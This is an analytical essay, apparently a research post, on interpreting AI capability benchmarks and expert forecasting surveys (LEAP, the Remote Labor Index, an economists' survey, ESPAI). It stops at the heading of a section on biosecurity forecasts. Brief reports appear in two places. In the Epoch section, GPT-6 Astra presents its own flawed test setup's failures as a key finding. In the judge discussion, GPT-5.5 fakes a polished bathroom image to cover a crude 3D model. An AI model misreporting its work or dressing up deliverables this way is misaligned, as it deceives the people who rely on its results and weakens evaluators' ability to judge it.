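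Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. This is a good objection to many claims about AI and jobs, but it is weak here because the scenario limits the assistant to such tasks.

AI has done worse on less tidy office work. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave leading models tasks that its own staff do regularly and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that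 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still did not meet the employee standard.

These failures are weaker evidence against the assistant claim than they seem. One of Epoch's tasks was planning a research project, which is hardly what FRI meant by well-scoped. Epoch had also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The charting task may well have been the closest to the slow scenario. An evaluation that drops the tasks AI has mastered will keep showing failures on those that remain.

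The assistant claim may not have come true in any particular month. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 6,000 text-based job tasks using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, and found that AI mostly improves broadly and continuously, with little sign of abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks. When improvement is gradual, two people with slightly different ideas of a "competent" assistant can disagree by a year or more about when AI became one.

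### Songs, complaints and dishwashers

The Remote Labor Index offers only indirect evidence about music. In 2025, AI matched professionals at several audio jobs, such as making sound effects for a retro video game and separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment. Neither job involves writing a song that listeners in a blind test would judge to be as good as one from a major label.

A test of that claim would have to measure the songs' quality. Whether listeners can identify the AI's song is a separate question, because they might dislike both songs without being able to tell them apart, or recognize the AI's song and prefer it. The testers would also have to decide how many attempts the AI gets. FRI's reliability condition suggests that the AI should produce such songs consistently, but record labels choose which songs to release, so comparing every AI song with only the released human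 ones would be too strict.

The index does not cover customer service, because the organisers excluded work that requires talking to the client. Company figures on complaints would need careful reading. Suppose a firm sends its AI the easiest 60% of complaints and the AI resolves 80% of those. The AI has resolved most of the complaints it received but only 48% of the firm's total (0.6 × 0.8), and FRI's phrase "resolve most complaints" could refer to either. A case may also be closed because the customer gave up. FRI asked about capability, and the figures will understate it if an AI knows the right answer but has no permission to issue a refund.

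Bouchard's evidence on household robots consisted of forecasts, not descriptions of what robots could do in 2025. Besides the Metaculus date of mid-2032, Bouchard cited Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, who expected a general-purpose humanoid for chores in about 2035. Experts surveyed in 2020 and 2021 had expected that within ten years automation could take over 47% of the time spent washing dishes. By late 2026, Anthropic was listing a score of 64.9% for Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test. That simulated result shows that robot control is improving, but not that a physical robot can handle wet plates.

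| Claim in the slow scenario | Late 2025 | Latest 2026 evidence | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of freelance software jobs of about 8 hours | At most 3.75% of mixed freelance projects | 41.3% of the same projects, by the developer's figure | The rate for software alone, including back-end work |
| Well-scoped assistant tasks of up to an hour | Near human parity on some common office tasks | Acceptable basic charts most of the time; broader office work still needs revision | How competent the human assistant is, and which tasks are well-scoped |
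| A 3-minute song as good as a major label's | Professional standard on some audio editing | Music transcription still out of reach | Song quality, which neither result measures |
| Most customer complaints resolved | Outside the Remote Labor Index | Outside the Remote Labor Index | What counts as resolved, and out of which complaints |
| A robot that makes coffee and loads a dishwasher in some homes | Forecasts of general household robots for the 2030s | 64.9% on a simulated robotics test | Performance in real kitchens |

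### What the cost and reliability conditions do

FRI's conditions on cost and reliability can each reverse a verdict. The AI's computing bill is limited to a professional's salary for "the same amount of time", which could mean the time a person would need for the whole job or, closer to the wording, the time the AI takes.

The average project in the Remote Labor Index cost $632.60 and took 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour. If an agent spent Fable 5's full $150 allowance on such a project and finished in two hours, it would cost less than a quarter of the freelancer's fee, but more than three times what a freelancer earns in two hours. The literal reading therefore lets an AI spend less the faster it works, which FRI is very unlikely to have intended. Even on the generous reading, $150 is not always cheap, since half of the projects cost $200 or less and some cost much less.

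The literal wording about the robot is oddly lenient. FRI limited the cost of computation but not the price of the machine, so an extremely expensive robot with modest computing costs would qualify.

Reliability affects how to read "half of all jobs". An AI with an even chance of success on every job would score about 50% on a test with one attempt per job. So would an AI that always succeeds on half of the jobs and always fails on the rest. Only the second AI could satisfy FRI's condition for half the jobs, and the first might not satisfy it for any. A score of 41.3% does not show which of them Fable 5.2 resembles more.

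The human baselines also differ. Mazeika and colleagues collected finished work that had successfully completed its project, so the human success rate in their data is 100% by construction. FRI's standard was the reliability of working professionals, who sometimes miss the brief or deliver late. That standard is easier to meet, but with acceptance rates of 2.5%, AI in 2025 would still have fallen short of it.

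The robot claim is also hard to reconcile with the reliability condition, because the slow scenario's robot needs occasional human guidance, which households would not accept from a professional cleaner. Respondents have to decide whether the general condition or the specific description takes priority.

### Every claim, most claims or the nearest match

Even if everyone agreed on whether AI met each of the five claims, they would still need a rule for combining the five verdicts into one. A strict rule would require AI to meet every claim, and a looser one would require it to meet most of them. A best-match question requires only that the scenario be closer overall than the others.

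Maria and Tom are two invented respondents in late 2025. Maria accepts the claims about songs, complaints and assistant tasks and rejects the other two. Tom accepts only the one about songs. Under the strict rule, both conclude that the slow scenario has not happened. Under the majority rule, Tom concludes the same, but Maria concludes that it has happened. If asked which of FRI's three scenarios best matches the present, both will choose the slow one.

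The result of the majority rule depends on how people count the claims. Maria accepts three claims out of five, but making coffee, unloading a dishwasher and loading it are arguably separate abilities. If she lists them separately, she accepts three out of seven and no longer has a majority, even though she hasn't changed her mind about any machine. Weighting can also change the result within a single claim. Manus completed 2.5% of the freelance projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, because it succeeded on lower-paid projects.

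Finding which of the three scenarios AI matches best cannot show whether the slow one has happened at all, since even the AI of 2015 would have matched it better than the other two.

The strict rule also has a problem, because FRI's description sets limits as well as achievements. In the slow scenario, AI rarely produces new and workable solutions to hard problems, and its novels need heavy rewriting. An AI that wrote publishable novels but couldn't load a dishwasher would exceed the scenario in one respect and fall short of it in another. If people read the limits as part of the scenario, uneven progress could take AI past the scenario without the whole description ever having been true.

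Whether the slow scenario seems to have already happened also depends on how readers interpret its examples. Bouchard observed in the discussion of *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* that some readers may take a list of abilities as complete, while others take it as a sample from hundreds or thousands of similar ones. A reader who takes the list as complete can count the song as achieved once AI has produced one. A reader who takes it as a sample would also consider whether AI can transcribe music, which the Center for AI Safety found it still could not do in 2026.

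So two informed people could easily have disagreed in 2025. FRI's panel answered in the summer, before the Remote Labor Index came out in October, so they relied on other tests and their own experience. A programmer who used AI every day for code, where it was strongest, saw better results than an architect who opened the files it produced.

Either of them could still have misjudged the work, even knowing a lot about AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the deliverables in real applications, and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on earlier models. On newer models it accepted far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where humans accepted 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have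 overestimated GPT-5.5's abilities.

FRI's jagged-capability caveat rules out the strict rule, so the lack of a household robot could not by itself refute the view that AI had reached the slow scenario in 2025. But that view still needed most of the other claims to be true, or at least the ones its holder thought important, and the caveat provides no evidence about them. It also doesn't stop people from leaving out whatever AI does badly. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter essay from late 2026, calls the model "almost" AGI on a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer and excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people. The same exclusions would remove the robot and much of customer service from the slow scenario, making it far easier to conclude that the scenario has already happened.

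## The same scenarios in a survey of economists

A forecast of economic growth in 2030 depends both on how capable AI becomes and on what effect that capability has on the economy. An economist who expects ordinary growth may doubt that AI will improve much, or may expect huge improvements that firms will take decades to use. Karger and colleagues reused LEAP's three scenarios in a survey designed to separate these two beliefs.

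The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who worked in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (about 3%) finished the survey. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and continent. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as a stronger interest in AI.

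Respondents gave a probability for each scenario. They then forecast growth, employment, inequality and other outcomes, first unconditionally and then assuming each scenario in turn. On average, the economists gave 38.6% to "slow", 47.4% to "moderate" and 14.0% to "rapid", for a combined 61.4% on moderate or rapid progress. Their median forecast for annual US GDP growth over the five years to 2030 was 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. Weighting these forecasts by the average probabilities gives about 2.5%, the same as the economists' median unconditional forecast.

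The researchers had encouraged this kind of consistency. They asked experts to reconsider any unconditional forecast that lay outside the range of their three conditional ones, and dropped any that stayed outside.

### Still a forecast of a vote

In the paper's main text, Karger and colleagues describe the scenario figures as each respondent's probability "that the world will end up in each of these scenarios". The question in the appendix is slightly different. It describes a panel of experts at the end of 2030 and asks how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice. David Mathers thought he was answering this question in LEAP. It is close to the direct question that titotal proposed, but it is still a metaprediction.

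The new wording removes one ambiguity. In LEAP, a forecaster could give 49% to "moderate" because she expected 49% of the panel to choose it. In the economists' survey, she should give it 100% if she is certain that it will win the most votes. A respondent who reads the question correctly and gives "moderate" 47% is therefore unsure which scenario will win.

However, the answer combines a view of AI with a view of other experts, and the researchers told respondents to consider both.

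### The comparison with LEAP

LEAP panellists answered an abridged version of the survey in February 2026, and the appendix compares the two sets of answers. The figures below are medians, in percent.

| Group | Slow, economists' survey | Slow, LEAP | Rapid, economists' survey | Rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39.9 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AI industry and policy experts | 30.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 23.0 |
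| Superforecasters | 40.5 | 26.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| General public | 30.0 | 28.0 | 19.0 | 20.0 |

LEAP's economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely as the other economists did. Both groups were economists, so the mix of professions can't explain the gap, but they may have differed in other ways. LEAP had recruited leading economists of AI, while most of the economists in the other survey worked on growth and technology more broadly. Karger and colleagues also suggest timing as an explanation, since all of LEAP's answers came in February or early March, while the others had been arriving since October. They call the difference early evidence that beliefs about AI timelines may be speeding up.

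That evidence looks weak beside LEAP's own earlier results. The middle half of LEAP's experts put "rapid" at between 10% and 30% in the summer of 2025, and did so again in February 2026. If the panel had become much more optimistic over the winter, its answers should have moved. But the wording of the question had also changed, which could have hidden a change of opinion.

The surveys were not independent either. Beneath the scenario question, the economists saw preliminary averages from LEAP's summer wave of 29.8% for "slow", 47.9% for "moderate" and 22.3% for "rapid". Their own average for "moderate" was within a point of LEAP's, but they put about 8 or 9 points more on "slow" and less on "rapid". Some of them may have used LEAP's averages as a starting point, in which case the similarities between the surveys are less informative than the differences.

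The higher chance of rapid progress made almost no difference to LEAP's economic forecasts. Without assuming any scenario, the median economist in both samples expected growth of 2.5% a year. In the rapid scenario, the medians were 3.0% in LEAP and 3.3% in the other survey. An extra 10 percentage points of probability on a scenario that adds about a point of growth should raise the overall forecast by only about 0.1 points.

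### Splitting the disagreement about growth

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance in the forecasts into four parts. Their appendix illustrates the method with two invented forecasters, called Nadia and Leo below. The method combines the slow and moderate scenarios into one.

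| Forecaster | Chance of rapid | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40% | 8.0% (standard deviation 0.9) | 2.0% (standard deviation 0.6) |
| Leo | 10% | 6.0% (standard deviation 0.9) | 2.4% (standard deviation 0.6) |

The calculation first pools their growth forecasts within each scenario. Nadia thinks the rapid scenario is four times as likely as Leo does, so her forecast for it gets four times the weight. The pooled forecast is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. The same procedure gives 2.24% for the combined slow and moderate scenario, a difference of 5.36 percentage points.

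To isolate their disagreement about AI, the method gives both forecasters the pooled growth figures and lets only their chances of rapid progress differ. Nadia's expected growth is then 0.4 × 7.6 + 0.6 × 2.24 = 4.38%, and Leo's is 2.78%. The variance of these two numbers is 0.65. A shorter route gives the same answer:

disagreement about AI = variance of the chances of "rapid" × (gap in growth)²

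The method isolates their disagreement about the economy by comparing their growth forecasts within each scenario. Their forecasts differ by 2 points in the rapid scenario, giving a variance of 0.64, and by 0.4 points in the other, giving a variance of 0.04. The average of these variances, weighted by the scenarios' average probabilities of 25% and 75%, is 0.19.

The rest of the variance is each forecaster's own uncertainty, either about which scenario will happen (4.74) or about growth within a scenario (0.47). The total variance is 6.05, and the middle column below shows each part's share of it. The last column shows the results for the real economists' forecasts of growth to 2030.

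| Source of variance | Nadia and Leo | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the chance of "rapid" | 11% | 0.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% |
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |

Nadia and Leo disagree mostly about AI, as Cunningham would expect. Almost all of the economists' disagreement about growth was over what would happen within a scenario, and the same was true for employment, household income and inequality. Most of the variance, however, came from uncertainty rather than disagreement, because the typical economist was very unsure of their own forecast.

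Economists disagree about AI, even though that disagreement accounts for only 0.3% of the variance. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario probabilities ranging from 16.8% to 60%. The share is tiny because the method multiplies disagreement about AI by the square of the gap in growth, and the economists' results imply a gap of only about 1 point, against more than 5 for Nadia and Leo. Even if the economists had disagreed as much as possible, with 14% certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it would not happen, their disagreement about AI would have made up only about 5% of the variance, with the pooled growth figures unchanged. That is less than a third of the share from disagreement within scenarios. Disagreement about AI therefore matters little for these growth forecasts, mainly because the economists expect even rapid progress to change growth only modestly by 2030.

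Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also moves a little disagreement about AI into the economic share. For example, two economists might both expect growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, and both assign a 10% probability to the rapid scenario. If one assigns 70% to slow and 20% to moderate, and the other assigns 20% to slow and 70% to moderate, their forecasts for the combined scenario differ by a third of a percentage point. The method counts this difference as disagreement about the economy. Even if half the panel answered like the first economist and half like the second, this would account for only about 7% of the economic disagreement.

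Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different AI systems for the same scenario. They think this had a limited effect, because most people who departed from the descriptions assumed faster progress in intellectual work and slower progress in robotics. They also say that the sample and the scenarios may have missed the most extreme expectations of rapid AI progress. This matters for their reply to Cunningham, because the disagreement between economists and the boldest people in the AI industry could still be mostly about AI.

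### The missing question about the present

The design separates AI capability in 2030 from its economic consequences, but not from AI capability at the time of the survey. Person A, who thinks the slow scenario has already happened, and person B, who expects AI to triple its score to reach that scenario, can give the same probabilities.

The 61.4% is a probability for a level of capability, which affects how to read the paper's headline that most respondents expect significant progress in AI. A respondent who thought the moderate scenario was nearly within reach in 2025 could give it a high probability while expecting little progress. Karger and colleagues see a tension between the 61.4% and growth forecasts close to the historical trend. They explain it mainly by slow adoption, the reason the economists gave most often. A high opinion of current AI could also be part of the explanation,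 since someone who expects only a small gain in capability has less reason to expect a jump in growth.

Beliefs about the present can also affect the conditional forecasts. A sees the slow scenario as AI much like today's, while B sees it as a large improvement, so B may forecast more growth even if they agree about economics. The method would count the difference between their forecasts as disagreement about economics.

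The paper's estimate of lost jobs has a similar weakness. By 2050, the economists expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 59.2% in the slow scenario and to 55.0% in the rapid one. The researchers attribute the 4.2-point difference, about 11 million people, to AI and round it to 10 million. This relies on what they call a simplifying assumption, that AI displaces hardly anyone in the slow scenario. The assumption fits A better than B, who may attribute part of the fall in the slow scenario to AI as well.

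The questionnaire does have a section on the current level of progress, but its five multiple-choice questions test how familiar respondents are with AI, and none asks which scenario best fits the present. One is about METR's estimate of the longest software tasks that AI could complete more than half the time in August 2025, with options from "a few minutes" to "a few weeks" (the answer was a few hours). Two others are about creative ideas and AI-generated art, and the remaining two are about how many programmers use AI and which kind of service robot sells best.

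Grouping respondents by their answer to the quiz's METR question could still give a rough measure of their beliefs about current AI capabilities, though only for software and similar technical work. The researchers told respondents not to look up the answers, so someone who chose "a few minutes" probably had a lower opinion of AI's programming ability than someone who chose "a few weeks".

A question about which scenario best fitted AI at the time of the survey would do this better, and would let the same method split disagreement about AI into two parts. Suppose two economists say that AI has already reached the slow scenario and give "rapid" probabilities of 30% and 20%, while two others say it has not and give 10% and 0%. The variance of the four probabilities is 125 squared percentage points. The group averages are 25% and 5%, which gives a variance of 100 between the groups and leaves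 25 within them. So 80% of the disagreement is associated with different views of current AI, and 20% is among people who share a view of current AI and mostly differ about progress. Multiplying both parts by the squared gap in growth would divide the 0.3% in the same proportions.

The 80% would not reflect views of current AI alone, because people who rate current AI highly may also expect faster progress. The split would show how strongly the two beliefs are correlated, but not whether one causes the other. The question would also need an option for people who think AI has not yet reached the slow scenario. Without it, nearly everyone could choose "slow" as the best match, and the method would wrongly attribute almost all the disagreement to progress.

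FRI left a section on current capabilities out of LEAP because of the burden on respondents. The economists' survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour, so that reason is much weaker here.

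## The AI Impacts surveys and the word “feasible”

FRI fixed a date and asked how capable AI would be by then. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) mostly names an ability and asks researchers when AI will have it. A predicted date, like a choice of scenario, combines a judgment of current capabilities with an expectation of progress. But ESPAI defines what AI can do at a given time in an unusual way, and it also asks about the progress researchers have already seen.

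AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The survey covers researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and, since 2023, in a leading journal. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the four rounds had 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents. Almost all of the questions in the first three rounds were identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

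The results of the latest round came out in September 2026, so its forecasts are based on the AI of 21 months earlier. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, says the researchers also acknowledge that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. This matters for ESPAI in particular because its definition of "feasible" requires respondents to judge what the best labs could do.

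### A year of work counted as the present

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 forecasts for 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving famous open problems in mathematics. Each respondent answered questions about four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

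The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* counts a task as feasible when a lab with as many resources as any in the field could "implement it in less than a year", and tells respondents not to consider whether the lab would want to. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* uses the same definition.

A task can therefore be feasible today even if no existing AI system can do it. One item on the list is assembling any LEGO set with ordinary robotics hardware. The task counts as feasible now if a respondent thinks a top lab could build a system for this in ten months, but not if she thinks the lab would need 14. To answer, she has to predict how a project that may never exist would go, so even a statement about the present includes a forecast of up to a year.

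This definition is useful because without it, respondents would have to forecast what labs will want to spend money on as well as what they will be able to do. For example, another task on the list is to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets with a two-legged robot. A lab might be able to build that robot but never see a reason to.

The drawback of "feasible" is that each answer also depends on how much the respondent thinks a determined lab could improve AI at the task. On the invented scale from 0 to 100, suppose AI can do a certain task once it reaches 60. Two respondents put current AI at 40 and expect it to gain 2 points a year. One thinks a determined lab could add 10 points on this task within a year, so for her the task becomes feasible when AI in general reaches 50, in five years. The other thinks the lab could add 25 points, and so considers the task feasible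 already. Their answers differ by five years even though they agree about current capability and general progress.

The definition also leaves open what may happen during the lab's year. "Implement" could mean that the lab must use known methods, or it could allow for new discoveries. It is also unclear whether the lab benefits from better general-purpose models that others release during the year. That could matter a great deal, given how quickly scores on the Remote Labor Index rose in 2026.

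A difference of one year hardly matters for a task that is decades away. Respondents in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing problems in mathematics within 27 years, and 26 years would mean much the same. A year matters most for tasks that AI can nearly do, where people disagree about whether AI can already do them.

FRI's rules for the LEAP scenarios are much stricter, because an AI system must actually have the capability. A laundry-folding robot that a lab could build next spring would pass the ESPAI test but not FRI's. In ESPAI, the one-year limit applies only to the list of tasks. For occupations, the question is whether machines "could be built" to do the work, with no limit on how long that would take. For AI that can do everything, respondents estimate when it will exist, though under the definition they are supposed to consider feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues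 use the word "feasible" for both individual tasks and AI that can do everything, which makes the dates look more comparable than they are.

### Tasks that AI could arguably do already

Although AI improved greatly between 2016 and 2023, Grace and colleagues kept all 32 original tasks in the AI Impacts survey, "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be achieved". This let them compare the rounds, but it also meant asking when AI would be able to do things it could arguably do already.

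GPT-4 had been available for about seven months when the 2023 survey opened. By then it was easy to argue that AI could write Python code for quicksort (a standard sorting method), answer factual questions that anyone could google, and write a high-school history essay that would get a good grade. But each task had conditions. The system had to produce quicksort from only a definition of a sorted list and a few examples of the method at work, whereas GPT-4 had almost certainly seen many quicksort programs in its training data. The factual answers had to be better than those of an expert with internet access, and the essay had to get past plagiarism detectors. Two respondents who knew exactly what GPT-4 could do might still have disagreed about whether it had done the tasks.

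Grace and colleagues name six tasks that the respondents as a group expected to take more than ten years to become feasible. They include wiring a new house and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, but none of the three tasks above. The group therefore gave each of those three at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033. That could be true whether nearly everyone believed AI could already do them or nearly everyone believed it would take several more years.

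The questionnaire had no option for "already feasible". Respondents who gave numbers of years could try to express this by writing 0 three times. The half of the sample that gave percentages could write 100% for 10, 20 and 50 years, but someone who was certain that AI would learn the task in nine years would give the same answer.

AI Impacts then processes the answers in a way that hides zeros. It fits a curve of the chance over time to each person's three answers, then averages the curves. Each curve is a gamma distribution, which starts from a chance of zero on the day of the survey and rises, so the average does too. The date at which the average reaches 50% must therefore be in the future, if only slightly, even for a task that every respondent considers finished. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the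 averaging require judgement calls. Fitting a curve to a row of zeros requires a judgement call because no gamma distribution fits it exactly.

The average can also hide a large minority. Suppose four out of ten respondents think a task is feasible now, and the other six are certain it will become feasible in exactly eight years. The average chance is about 40% for the first eight years and then jumps to 100%, so the even-chance date is eight years away. The range from 25% to 75%, which Grace and colleagues also plot, would partly reveal the disagreement because it would begin almost at the date of the survey.

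Finished tasks can also affect the comparison between rounds. From 2022 to 2023, the even-chance date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, and on average it moved one year earlier. A date can move later without researchers becoming more pessimistic. If everyone considered a task feasible in both years, its date would move from just after the first survey to just after the second, more than a year later. Some of the 11 tasks may have moved for this reason. If so, the average understates how much researchers brought forward their forecasts for unfinished tasks.

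A respondent who gives a future date for a task that AI already seems able to do may not know about the latest systems. Biosecurity experts, for example, have made forecasts about a capability that AI already had. Or she may know about the latest systems but interpret the task's conditions strictly. The question's wording may also have led her to a stricter reading, because "How many years until" suggests that the task is not yet feasible, and someone trying to give a sensible answer may look for a version that AI still can't do.

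Six tasks came with notes about earlier AI systems, which could also mislead. All six notes dated from 2016, though AI Impacts had updated some of them by 2022. For example, it reworded a statement that Neural Turing Machines "have not been able to" do a task so that it covered only "the original" machines. But the note for recognising a new object from a single picture still began with "Currently", described AI as often needing hundreds of examples, and cited research from 2015 and 2016. Respondents who relied on it would have started their forecasts from AI that was at least six years old.

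### How far a field has come

Another set of ESPAI questions asks for no forecast at all. Each respondent names the area of AI in which they have worked longest and considers three levels of progress in it: where the area was when they started (A), where it is now (B), and where it would have to be for AI to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks the area studies (C). They then estimate how much of the distance from A to C the area has covered so far:

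share covered = (B − A) / (C − A)

AI Impacts labels this part of the questionnaire "outside view", a forecasting term for predicting from a track record instead of from the details of a case. The track record does give a simple forecast. If an area has covered a share *f* of the distance in *T* years and continues at the same average pace, the time left is

years left = T × (1 − f) / f

Suppose someone has worked in computer vision for 20 years and thinks the area has come 10% of the way in that time. That is half a percentage point a year, so the remaining 90 points would take another 180 years at that rate.

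This calculation assumes that the pace stays constant, that "human level" keeps the same meaning for two centuries, that the respondent remembers the starting point correctly, and that each percentage point takes the same amount of work. Small changes in the estimate also have large effects. If the same respondent had answered 5%, the result would be 380 years, and if she had answered 20%, it would be 80.

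The assumption about the pace is the most doubtful. In a follow-up question, respondents say whether progress was faster in the first or the second half of their time in the area, and in 2023 most chose the second half. Suppose that progress in computer vision was twice as fast in the second decade as in the first. Progress would then have been about 3.3 points in the first decade and 6.7 in the second, and the forecast would depend on the pace after that.

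| Future pace | Years left |
|---|---|
| The average of the past 20 years | 180 |
| The pace of the second decade | 135 |
| Twice as fast in each new decade as in the one before | about 29 |

All three forecasts fit the same two answers, because the follow-up question asks which half was faster, not by how much. The median respondent in 2023 had also worked in their area for only five years, so they were comparing two periods of two and a half years, which is little evidence for a trend over decades.

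Although the question is about the past and the present, its answer too is mixed, because it depends on both the current level of AI and the level when the respondent started. Suppose that human level is 100 and two colleagues agree that their area is now at 55. One started 20 years ago, when the area was at 10, and has seen it cover 45 of the 90 points to human level, or 50%. The other started two years ago, when it was at 50, and has seen it cover 5 of 50 points, or 10%. The percentages are far apart even though the colleagues agree about current AI and, at a constant pace, their answers imply nearly the same time to human level, 20 and 18 more years. The percentage therefore means little without the number of years the respondent has worked in the area, which AI Impacts also asks for.

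These answers would be most useful alongside a forecast for the same area. If the computer-vision researcher expected human-level abilities in 30 years, she would be expecting 3 points of progress a year, six times the half a point a year she had seen. This would show how much of her forecast depended on faster progress. ESPAI asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks and occupations, and when it will be able to do everything, but not when it will reach human level in the respondent's own area.

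### All tasks and all occupations

Two ESPAI questions about AI that can replace people entirely provide the survey's most striking evidence that wording matters. One is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about "full automation of labor", which occurs when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both include an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the dates by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of each; the latest are from Portfolio.

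| Round | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | over 60 years later | over 60 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one, and one would expect the two dates to be close together. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what explains it, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and then name an occupation that they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific hard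 cases may make complete automation seem further away. Some respondents may also count physical work as part of occupations but not tasks, or may assume that firms have to adopt the machines, despite the instruction.

None of these explanations requires anyone to be wrong about current AI. AI Impacts randomly assigned the questions, so the two groups should have had similar opinions of the AI of 2023, and differences in those opinions cannot explain the 69-year gap. A respondent with perfect knowledge of current AI could produce the whole gap by reading one question as about capability and the other as about adoption, while someone who badly misjudged current AI could give the same date for both. Bouchard was therefore right to cite the gap as evidence of how much wording matters, but it does not support Crisford's separate point about confusing current capabilities with expected progress.

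Current AI capabilities could still have influenced the answers. The word "task" may make people think of a chatbot and the word "surgeon" of a robot, and AI in 2023 was much better at conversation than at surgery. If so, the two groups had different current abilities in mind when they made their forecasts. But this is a guess, and testing it would require asking respondents what AI could already do.

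The two ways of asking for dates provide a cleaner test of wording, because both use the same definition. In 2023, respondents who were asked for the number of years until each probability gave AI an even chance of doing all tasks within 17 years. Those who were asked for probabilities at fixed years gave it an even chance within 34 years. This 17-year difference can't come from the groups' views of current AI either, because AI Impacts assigned people to the versions at random. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives a date of 2047.

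### What thinking aloud can reveal

Before running a survey, AI Impacts tests its questions by having people take the survey while explaining aloud what they think each question means and how they arrive at an answer. Katja Grace describes this method in a 2025 post, AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the 2023 round, the researchers interviewed AI researchers and students while designing the new questions.

Having respondents talk aloud can reveal what they think of current AI, which can't be learned from a number alone. For example, someone might read the essay task and remark that ChatGPT can already do it. If she then writes "3 years", the interviewer can ask what she thinks is missing. Talking aloud would also distinguish person A from person B, who both expect AI to reach 45 in 2030, because A would say that AI is already close to 45 and B would say that it still has to improve a lot.

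It can also show how people misread a question. The suggestions that some respondents leave physical work out of "tasks", or include adoption in "occupations", came partly from Grace and colleagues' experience of question testing. But clearer wording would make new answers harder to compare with old ones, and AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical so that it can report changes over time. It can give a new version to a random part of the sample, as it did for two questions in 2023, but each version then gets fewer answers.

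Interviews with a few people also can't show how common a misreading is among thousands of respondents. They are poor at detecting mistaken beliefs about AI, because an interviewer will notice one only if she knows what AI can do. For example, a person who confidently explains that no AI can transcribe speech in a noisy room has understood the question but is wrong about AI. Anchoring is also hard to detect, since people often don't notice that an example has influenced them.

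Some misunderstandings remained in the 2023 survey despite the testing. About 7% of participants (196) gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Others entered a calendar year, such as 2033, where the question asked for a number of years. AI Impacts could remove or correct these answers because they were visibly wrong. But an answer of "10 years" from someone who underestimates current AI looks normal, and only the few respondents randomly given a comment box could explain what they meant.

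## Biosecurity experts who forecast a capability that already existed

A forecast that AI will be able to do a task in "10 years" looks odd if someone then tests current AI and finds that it can already do it. This happened in 2025 to an FRI study of whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could make human-caused epidemics more likely. The study asked respondents when AI would reach certain capabilities. Within a few months of the survey, researchers tested one of those capabilities and found that AI already had it.

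### What FRI asked

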